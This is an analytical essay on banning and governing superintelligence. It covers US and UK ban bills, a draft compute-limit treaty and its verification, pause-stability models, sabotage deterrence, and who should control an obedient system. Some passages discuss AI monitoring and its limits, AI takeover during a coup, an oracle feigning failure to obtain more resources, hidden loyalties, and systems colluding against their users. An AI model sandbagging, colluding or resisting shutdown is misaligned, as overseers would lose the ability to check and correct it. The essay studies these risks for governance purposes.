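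They do answer the second question, with what they call coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act on that. They would include all living humans, because they expect many groups that disagree could accept this as a starting point. People not yet born would count only to the extent that the living care about them, or would care if they knew more.

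The advice makes sense for anyone who thinks a launch now would almost certainly kill everyone, because people don't need to agree on how to use a system if no one would survive to use it. It also lets people who would welcome a kind machine ruler support a ban alongside people who would never accept one. It is less convincing for someone who puts the launch risk at 5%. To decide whether that is too high, they need to know what they would get in return, who else would get it, and whether they could change their minds afterwards.

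## Enforcing a decision not to build

If world leaders took Yudkowsky and Soares's advice and decided against a launch now, they would have to define a system that nobody has built, detect any attempt to build it, and stop that attempt before it succeeded.

These tasks interfere with each other. People are afraid of what a superintelligence could do, so it is natural to define the banned system by its abilities, but a developer can measure those only after training it. Computing power is easy to measure beforehand but predicts the system's abilities only roughly. Punishment also tends to come too late, because a failed launch may leave no courts and a successful one may give the offender control of a system more powerful than the police. Those enforcing a ban therefore have to catch people while they are still preparing.

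### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI below that level until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

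The sponsors narrowed their published definition between the two dates. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released at the announcement, Sanders and Casar included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains". An AGI that only equalled people at most work would meet the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

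The release leaves open whose performance a system has to exceed. The best models of 2026 may already beat an average adult at most kinds of purely mental work, but they do not beat the leading expert in every field. The new department could settle this by publishing tests, as regulators often do when Congress gives them a general standard. Tests would help less with the part about disempowering humanity, because nobody can safely check whether a system could do that.

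According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need the department's permission to develop or distribute advanced models and its approval before deploying them. The department could order a company to take a dangerous system off the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also monitor frontier systems at every stage, including while they are still in the laboratory.

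Individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its assets and intellectual property and face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

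Whether these penalties would deter anyone depends on the chance of getting caught. In the two-company game with r at 3/4, a penalty just above 1/4 was enough if it was certain to be imposed. If a company thinks regulators catch only one violation in ten, the penalty has to be above 2.5, or two and a half times the whole benefit of starting. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it might take the risk if it expects superintelligence to be worth more than that. The prospect of 20 years in prison may still deter its executives.

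Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits the bill would ban. The press release supports this objection, stating that AI models can already get round restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. Casar says in the same release that the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. A company like Anthropic, where Claude leads a quarter of the research, might have to change how it works the day the bill took effect.

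The sponsors could reply that this is the purpose of the bill. They also treat the two cases differently, since the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from existing systems but the destruction of a superintelligence. The bill therefore wouldn't outlaw all of today's AI, but an engineer still couldn't tell from it which capabilities are illegal. Removing them can also be difficult, because a model that finds security holes for a defender can find them for an attacker. The bill should define "dangerous" more clearly, since people could face long prison sentences for breaking it.

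Some AI company employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Justifying the bill's permanent prohibition would take a stronger claim.

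The bill is still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Narrower measures may have better prospects. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to fast-track pending bills on AI oversight.

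### The British bill and the case for acting early

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill in September 2026 that would prohibit the development of superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, proposed by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills rarely become law unless the government makes time for them, and they lapse at the end of the parliamentary session. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects both countries' bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

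Parliament has shown more support for regulation in general. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two houses had backed a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, *The Guardian* reported. Not all of them are likely to vote for Sobel's bill, since one can want binding rules without wanting a ban.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. This is good advice if the next serious accident could be too severe to recover from. An early ban is also easier to enforce, because only a few companies can afford the necessary chips. However, legislators have to write the law before anyone knows which methods are dangerous, so they may ban harmless work or miss the real threat. They can amend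 a law that turns out to be too broad, so acting too early seems a smaller mistake than acting too late, as long as somebody reviews the ban regularly.

A British ban would directly affect one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But Google could move the work to California, and if the work were banned there too, developers in other countries could continue.

### A draft treaty

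In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe how a worldwide halt could work. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

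The two governments would therefore lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or threatening sanctions. The two would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

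The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, measured in FLOP. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval and monitoring, and above 10^24 training would be illegal. The upper limit is low enough that the treaty would forbid anyone to retrain DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

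Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use and intelligence work. New chips would be easier to track because few companies make them. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could show whether they were training a new model or running an existing one.

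Someone with an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could break the ban, but only slowly. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, the cluster would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. It would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week, however, so the approval rule would be easy to evade near its lower end. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 3,200 chips for a year, which would cost around $100 million at the same price and be much harder to hide.

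The limits would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. If algorithmic efficiency kept growing threefold a year, as in the economists' calibration for recent progress, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. To keep that model out of reach, the coalition would have to lower the ban's threshold to 10^22 FLOP, which 16 chips can reach in a week. The 16-chip limit would then have to fall as well, and inspectors would eventually have to look for computers in people's homes.

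For this reason the draft also restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Research on training one model across many scattered computers, for example, would make verification harder by letting people get round the chip limit. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, because capabilities could then increase too fast for inspectors to respond.

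If a country breaks the rules or refuses to join, the coalition can respond with export controls on chips and the machines that make them, then with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it would disrupt the country's development of superintelligence. The halt is meant to last until developers can build a superintelligence without the risks of extinction, war and misuse, which may take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign such an agreement, and propose reaching it in stages.

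### Catching forbidden research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors could enforce the research restrictions. According to an analysis it cites, researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually have to test its best ideas on more chips, which would make the team easier to detect.

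The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI. He also expects most of them to obey a law with serious penalties, and guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

If the guess is right, training would become cheaper much more slowly. Suppose effort falls to 10% and progress slows in proportion. The hundredfold gain in efficiency would then take 42 years instead of four. If progress depends only on the square root of effort, because the remaining researchers pursue the most promising ideas, it would take 13 years. Either way, a ban on research gives much more time than a limit on chips alone, although a single unexpected breakthrough could shorten both estimates.

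Scher lists 28 possible measures, grouped by target: secret projects, organisations that have declared themselves, registered chips, and the spread of dangerous algorithms and models. For declared organisations, he suggests permanent auditors, like the inspectors who have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI tools that check research code for violations. For secret projects, he puts whistleblowers first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, and asylum for informants' families.

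Whistleblowers could be very useful for exposing secret projects. If each person on a project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year (an invented figure), a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of being exposed that year, and one with 20 people would have an 18% chance. A government could lower both figures by picking loyal staff and threatening their families.

AI systems that do the research themselves would make a secret project smaller and harder to find. Scher points out that these systems are easy to copy, and some may run on ordinary computers. Inspectors can monitor an AI far more closely than they could ethically monitor a person, but this helps only at laboratories that cooperate, not with copies running in places inspectors haven't found. A verification system designed for 2026 could therefore become obsolete within a few years, which supports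 Miotti's argument for starting early.

Inspection rights also matter only if governments use them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory, and the inspected member has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. A superintelligence treaty would probably need routine inspections that no government has to request, because requesting one amounts to an accusation.

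### How long a pause could hold

Even a well-designed treaty can become harder to enforce with every month it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If either secretly resumes development, the other needs to find out and respond before the advance becomes decisive. Gan calls the time available for this the response window.

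| Assumption in the baseline | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag at the start | 6 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Time the follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Share of the follower's early progress that comes from the leader's ideas | 81% | Implied by the two figures above |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
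| Growth of research capacity | Doubles every 12 months | Implied by diminishing returns to computing power |
| Time to answer a secret advance by the leader | 12 months throughout | Assumed |

The follower takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag because it learns a lot from the leader but has less to learn as the gap closes. However, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, even if they obey every rule. After two years of this, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12, although the gap in capability hasn't changed.

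A shorter window requires more monitoring, because inspectors have to find a violation sooner. The pause can last only while each country gains at least as much from cooperating as the cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, this requires a window of at least 6.89 months, so the pause can last until month 18.9, when the window becomes shorter than that. If both countries also carry out verified safety research during the pause, it can last until month 25.5, because they gain more from cooperating and have less reason to cheat. Without that research, halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause from month 18.9 to month 31.8.

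Doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the first day. In the model, the monitoring needed is roughly inversely proportional to the window, so this raises the minimum window to about 13.8 months, and the countries start with only 12. Closer rivals have a similar problem. A follower still six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is already below the minimum.

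The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is almost twice as long as even the cheaper monitoring allows in Gan's example. His figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast, because he describes his numbers as a scenario, not estimates, and nobody has measured what either government would gain from a pause. The mechanism he describes is more convincing than the date, because it depends mainly on computing power growing during the pause. A treaty could make a pause last longer by limiting how many new chips each side may install, which would be a more useful addition to the Scher draft than another way of interviewing researchers.

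Gan's results also bear on the objection that a ban rewards countries that refuse to join. In his model, a leader that stops alone keeps its lead for a year, longer than the six months Scher and colleagues expect, and then loses it. Some domestic rules could even do harm. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly limit on risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance of one worldwide, because it slows the leader late in development, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Measures that reduce the follower's own research or the ideas it gets from the leader make it take longer to catch up. The American bill includes export controls and calls for international agreements, so it at least partly addresses the objection. If those measures failed, the permanent ban would leave the decision whether to build superintelligence to whichever country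 ignored it.

### Threatening sabotage instead

States might prevent a launch without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI, and that the threat of sabotage would deter the attempt. The paper, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb data centres if those failed.

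Threatening to sabotage a rival's project is attractive because neither side has to trust the other or admit inspectors. But a state still needs to know when the project has advanced far enough to justify an attack, and gradual self-improvement may not make that moment obvious. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to happen before the superintelligence is launched, so states would have to act on intelligence reports that might be wrong.

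Suppose a rival tries to build superintelligence in 2% of years. A state's spies notice 90% of these attempts, but they also raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Only 27% of alarms would then be correct, so if the state attacked after every alarm, nearly three in four attacks would hit a country that was doing nothing forbidden. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, 79% of alarms would be correct. Threats of sabotage therefore work much better with a treaty that provides for inspections than in place of one. Without inspections, a nervous state might also hide and scatter its data centres, which would make the next alarm even less reliable.

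An attack might also only cause a delay, because chips and buildings can be replaced and the algorithms survive if anyone has a copy. Still, some threat of force may be unavoidable. Scher and colleagues keep it as a last resort, because sanctions alone might not stop a government that expects superintelligence to make it the most powerful in the world. They would at least tell every government in advance what it must not do.

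The two governments that would have to lead any treaty have begun to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel would be valuable even if the talks produced nothing else, because it could prevent a false alarm from leading to an attack. But letting the other side's inspectors into its data centres would be a much harder step for either government than agreeing to discuss superintelligence.

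### Surveillance, power and lost benefits

The measures that would catch a secret project could also help an oppressive government. Scher's list includes software that monitors employees, lie detectors, and sting operations against researchers who might be willing to break the law. He warns that some of his measures may prove undesirable. At first, they would affect a small group of specialists and the owners of very expensive chips. Most people would not notice them, just as they hardly notice nuclear inspections. But as training gets cheaper, the measures would have to cover more people. If a dangerous system could one day run on a few home computers, a government would have to choose between letting people build it and monitoring everybody's machines.

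The treaty would also concentrate power. The governments of two countries with about a fifth of the world's people would decide what everyone else may build, and one of them doesn't hold competitive national elections. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule but believe the present course creates more, since whoever controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone. Their view is plausible if superintelligence is near and someone can control it. If it is decades away, the world would be giving up real freedom now to prevent a loss of freedom that is still far off. Either way, the council should admit more countries early, and a ban must bind governments' own laboratories so that it doesn't give the state a monopoly.

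The other large drawback of a ban is what people would lose while it lasted. Someone who puts the launch risk at 1% and expects superintelligence to cure most diseases has good reason to oppose both bills and the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt would sacrifice useful capabilities, hurt the AI industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They also accept that a ban is usually a poor way to handle a dangerous technology. But they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable, given that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly.

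That is a strong answer to anyone who accepts the 10%, but it doesn't justify every part of the draft. A computing limit can't distinguish a general system from a narrow one. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took just over 10^24 FLOP to train, according to its developers, so similar research would be illegal unless the coalition made an exception. Such medical models are among the best alternative ways to find the cures people would lose by waiting. Allowing them would give cheats another way to disguise forbidden training, but a coalition that already has inspectors in every large data centre could probably manage the risk.

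### Lifting a ban

The American bill has no end date, so it would stay in force until a future Congress repealed it. The Scher draft would allow the halt to end, but only if its executive council agreed that superintelligence had become safe, and members could disagree for selfish reasons. A country that had fallen behind might want the halt to continue, and one that had secretly prepared might want it to end.

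Ending the pause suddenly would be dangerous even if both countries had kept every promise. At the growth rate Gan assumes, computing power would increase about a thousandfold during a five-year pause, and research capacity 32-fold. Growth may well be slower, particularly if companies that cannot train new models buy fewer chips. But developers would still restart with far more chips than they had before, and could pass through the dangerous stage in weeks instead of months. To keep the benefit of the delay, a coalition would have to raise the training limit gradually, check each new generation of models before allowing the next, and keep its inspectors in place long after the pause ended.

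## Governing its use if it is built

Suppose a coalition has lifted its ban in stages, and a developer has built a superintelligence that follows instructions. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) argues that people should not build such machines unless someone can show that they are reliably stable and obedient, although he doubts that humanity will wait that long. Even if a machine passed his test, people would still have to decide who may give it orders, what they may ask it to do, whether it may keep improving itself, and who receives the benefits.

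Self-improvement needs its own rule because each improved version is a new system, and nobody has tested whether it obeys. If each version had an independent 1% chance of no longer obeying, the chance of losing control at some point in fifty versions would be about 40%. It would be safer to permit one version at a time and test each before allowing the next.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

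Bostrom's 2014 book sorted superintelligent systems into four types according to how people would use them. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, covers three of these types, and a companion post covers the fourth, tools.

| Type | What it does | What people still decide | How they could lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Only answers questions | What to ask, and whether to act on the answer | The operator misuses the answers, or the answers steer people |
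| Genie | Carries out one command, then waits | Each command | It follows the words and not the intention, or people approve a plan they don't understand |
| Sovereign | Pursues open-ended aims by itself | The aims, before it starts | The aims are wrong and the system resists correction |
| Tool | Works like ordinary software, without aims of its own | Each use | Training gives it aims by accident, or users let it make their decisions |

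An oracle seems the safest of these because people can confine it and ignore what it tells them. They could even use an oracle they distrust by putting the same question to several oracles, or by asking only for answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. They could not easily check a claim about what a drug does over thirty years. *From Superinelligence*, an unsigned set of notes on the book, also warns that an oracle could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, with little protection if the operator is foolish.

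Yudkowsky has long argued that an oracle would need goals, because to answer a hard question it has to decide what to learn and how to think about the question. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 16* adds that many questions have no simple true answer. If a government asks whether to raise taxes, the oracle has to leave out almost everything it knows, and the government's decision may depend on what it leaves out. Another reader suggests limiting the energy the oracle can use on each question, so that it doesn't have enough to work out how to trick anyone. A third replies that the oracle could pretend to fail at hard questions until people gave it more energy.

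A genie carries out commands in the world, so a badly worded one can do harm before anyone notices. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) repeats Stuart Armstrong's example of an AI that is told to keep people "safe and happy" and puts them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips. A genie could describe its plan before carrying it out, but Grace doubts that this would help much. The future is too large to describe in full, so the genie has to choose which details to mention. If it has misunderstood some of what people value and doesn't know which parts, it won't know which details would alarm them.

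People have the least day-to-day control over a sovereign, but Bostrom does not think it is clearly the most dangerous type. A single person may control an oracle or a genie, and that person may be cruel. The science writer Clay Farris Naff, commenting on Grace's notes, sees this as a reason to give a system some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command.

Bostrom defines a tool as a system not designed to pursue goals, such as a route planner. He worries that a powerful enough search for solutions would still behave much like an agent, because it could find plans with dangerous steps. Competition is another problem, because people are slow and a company that lets its tool act without them will get more done. The 30,000 agents at work on Anthropic's research platform in August show that companies already find this worthwhile.

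Any of the four types can do roughly what the others do. For example, an engineer could turn an oracle into a genie by connecting it to robots that act on its answers. So the type is a rule about how the system is used, and someone has to do the work of enforcing it. Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion decisions. A person who reviewed one decision a minute, eight hours a day for 250 days a year, would review 120,000 a year, so a billion would take more than 8,000 people a full year. One person could review the 20,000 or so blocked actions in about two months, but would not see anything the monitor had let through.

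### The danger of obedience

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A leader with an obedient superintelligence would not need soldiers, police or officials, so they could not stop him by refusing orders.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or of a company could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others then install throughout an army or a government. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

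Such a regime could also last much longer than earlier ones. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) point out in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that automated security and surveillance would let rulers stay in power without support from the public or other elites. Dictators now eventually die, and their successors sometimes relax the rules. A ruler with the 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's models might keep power for centuries, and the system could go on enforcing his instructions after his death.

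A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a coup would also make it easier for the AI itself to take over. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily have people check it during the coup. If the AI then handed them power, that would be good evidence that it was aligned with them, but the evidence wouldn't benefit anyone else.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, even when the company's own leaders give the order. Outside auditors would check the systems for secret loyalties. Several independent groups would have access to the most capable systems, and developers would record how their staff used them. Governments would require the AI in their armed forces to obey the law and would avoid depending on a single system.

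These are sensible measures, and most would be useful long before anyone built a superintelligence. But a system that refuses unlawful orders has to judge which orders are unlawful, and a leader might change the law first. A system that can refuse a tyrant might also, by mistake, refuse people who are trying to correct it. Developers could reduce this conflict by designing the system so that it can decline to act but never resists a shutdown. People who found a fault could then still switch it off, and a tyrant whose orders it refused would have to find another system.

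Requiring several people to approve any major order is a safeguard that relies less on the system's judgement. Suppose five people hold keys, and each has an independent 10% chance of going along with an abuse of power. If one key is enough, the chance of abuse is 41%. If three are needed, it falls to about 0.9%. Requiring all five would cut it to 0.001%, but any one holder could block a good order. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the five-key rule would block 41% of good orders, compared with about 0.9% under the three-key rule.

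The keyholders would not be independent if they all belonged to the same party or worked for the same company. The system might also persuade them to agree. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. A person's agreement would then mean little. They suggest treating consent as valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. This protects people only if the adviser is about as capable as the persuader and different people control the two.

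### Who should control it

In his 2014 book, Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. Brundage thinks the principle is worthy but isn't sure how much of an advance it is, because people had already called for building values into the design and governance of technology. He also finds few concrete proposals in the book's final chapters. Bostrom's 2016 paper with Dafoe and Flynn is more specific about what a good arrangement would achieve, and groups its criteria under four headings, but it also leaves the design to others.

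Efficiency covers the speed of progress, safety, stability and the ability to prevent a catastrophe. Allocation covers who gets wealth and power. Population covers the treatment of digital minds, if any AI systems can suffer, and the number that people may create. Process covers the quality of decisions, including whether the people in charge are wise, understand the technology and can act quickly.

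The table applies these criteria to four possible arrangements. The assessments are not from the paper.

| Who controls it | Efficiency | Allocation | Population | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Expert and fast, but rivals push it to take risks | Owners benefit first | May profit from overworking digital minds | Few people decide |
| One state | Can stop dangerous projects at home, but may alarm rivals | Citizens benefit first | Can make rules only for its own territory | Courts and elections help while they keep their power |
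| Joint international project | Ends the race between members | Easiest to share widely | Members can agree on common rules | Wide consent, but a risk of deadlock |
| Several systems that check one another | Hard to stop a catastrophe that any one of them could cause | Power stays spread out | Work may move to wherever the rules are weakest | No single person can take over, but nobody is in charge |

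Efficiency and allocation can conflict. Suppose somebody discovers a weapon that is cheap to make and could kill everyone. Bostrom and his co-authors think that preventing its use might take intensive surveillance or a single authority that nobody can challenge. But an authority that powerful could also rule everyone. They do not say how to weigh the two dangers. The answer presumably depends on whether such a weapon is possible, which nobody knows.

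Wealth should be easier to share. The paper considers a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth, paid for with 5% of world output. The world economy would have to grow to about 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which would take a little over 40 years at the 10% growth in Jones's model. A government that rich could make everybody comfortable by giving away a very small share of its wealth, so whether its controllers cared about other people at all would matter more than how generous they were. If any given controller has a 20% chance of caring nothing for outsiders, everybody else faces a 20% risk of getting nothing under a single controller. With four independent controllers who each hold a share, the risk falls to 0.16%.

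Governments should agree on shares before anyone knows which of them will get the system first. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives, and governments that are unsure of getting the system first have a similar reason to accept a guaranteed share. Once one of them has the system, it has much less reason to bargain. Bostrom and his co-authors add that everyone exposed to the risk should receive some of the benefit, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI.

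An otherwise good arrangement could fail on the population criterion. If digital minds could vote, one that doubled its copies every day would outnumber 100 million human voters in 27 days. A democracy would have to deny such minds an equal vote, limit how many of them people may create, or let whoever can afford the most copies win elections. The paper's suggestions include dividing one vote between the original and its copies, which would remove the electoral reason to copy.

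Having several systems check one another appeals to people who distrust any single controller. This works only if no system gets far ahead and the systems don't share the same flaw. The leading American companies are a few months apart, which may be close enough for a balance while progress takes years, but not if one system could improve itself decisively in weeks. Systems trained by similar methods might also all fail together, or cooperate against the people they serve.

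A joint international project does best overall, mainly because it removes the fear that somebody else will build the superintelligence first and control it. It would still need a rule for urgent decisions, such as approval by three out of five keyholders from different countries, and independently built systems to monitor the main one. No such project exists, and the two governments that would have to lead it have so far agreed only to talk. If they can't agree, one elected government under strong courts seems better than one company, since voters and judges would have at least some way to object. This is true only if the safeguards against coups are in place first, because a government already has an army.

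### What to ask of it first

Whoever controls the system has to give it a first task. Three proposals try to avoid settling humanity's future all at once.

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes an AI guardian only moderately more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above us as we are above apes. The guardian would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and it would prevent dangerous technologies while people worked out how to build something better. Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It could not rewrite its goals or quickly raise its own intelligence, and it would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel, an AI researcher, compares the guardian to government, which he finds offensive but necessary.

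If the guardian worked, it would remove much of the reason to hurry. People now alive would get the cures that Bostrom's argument for an early launch relies on, without anyone starting open-ended self-improvement. *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a guardian safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. Goertzel thinks it is much easier to keep a system's goals fixed if it does not radically change itself. He is probably right, but someone still has to specify the goals correctly. One of his proposed goals is to avoid anything that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance, which gives a minority no protection. Another is to stay open to the suggestion that it has misread its goals, but he admits that it might misread that goal too.

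The guardian's 200-year term also adds to the risk. If it had a 0.1% chance of going wrong each year, the chance of it going wrong at some point in the term would be about 18%. It might also never hand over power. Goertzel chose 200 years for convenience. His 2012 academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would hold back superintelligence for ever.

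The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a long reflection. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, before doing anything it can't undo. MacAskill makes a similar case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). People could meanwhile go on living, trading and inventing, but they would put off choices such as settling other galaxies or permanently setting a superintelligence's values. On the impersonal view, the delay itself would sacrifice almost no value.

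The economist Robin Hanson has objected that only a very powerful world government could hold everyone back for so long, and that such a government might not want the period to end. This is a serious problem because the reflection is meant to keep values from becoming fixed too early, and a government that controls what people may do for centuries would also influence what they come to value. A superintelligence that advised people during the debate could do the same. The proposal is more practical as a rule about particular decisions. For example, an international project could require a delay of several decades and a second vote before making any instruction to the system permanent, which would need far less power than supervising all of civilisation.

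Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, would have the AI work out what people would want if they were better informed. This would spare its makers from having to write down the right values, so they needn't impose their own. But people might still disagree however much they learned. Suppose three equally large groups, all fully informed, rank three futures in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever future the AI chose, two-thirds of people would prefer the same alternative to it.

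In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI could look for principles the groups share and fall back on those. It would only have to solve enough problems to avoid a catastrophe. In the example, it might let each group live in its own way, if the three futures can coexist. This makes the proposal more modest and plausible.

The main objection is that nobody could check the result. If the AI concluded that better-informed people would want something that horrifies actual people, nobody could tell whether it was right. Giving actual people a veto would help, but they might reject the conclusions that the method exists to find. Goertzel adds that carrying out the idea would take astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science. No one has since shown how to do it.

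### When people can no longer check

All of these arrangements depend on somebody being able to tell whether the system has done what it was asked. This is realistic for some work, even if the system is far more intelligent than its overseers. People can check a proof they couldn't have found themselves, and they can see whether a bridge stands. But they can't check a century-long plan for the world economy by waiting for the results, because by then it would be too late to choose another.

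Other AI systems could do some of the checking, as Anthropic's monitor does now. People would then need some reason to believe that the monitor was honest and capable enough to understand a system that they could not. Independently built monitors would help, since a disagreement between them would at least show people where to look. People would learn much less from agreement between the monitors if they understood none of them.

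At Conitzer's third level, where people cannot follow the system's reasoning at all, they could keep the formal right to command it without knowing whether it obeyed. Their position would be close to benign management at best. Letting the system improve itself past the point where people can check its work therefore means giving up control, even if every version so far has been obedient. This favours the proposal from OpenAI's leaders to limit how far a system may exceed human abilities, provided someone other than the developer decides when to raise the limit. It also means people have to make the rules about keys, shares and permanent instructions before the launch, while they can still enforce them.

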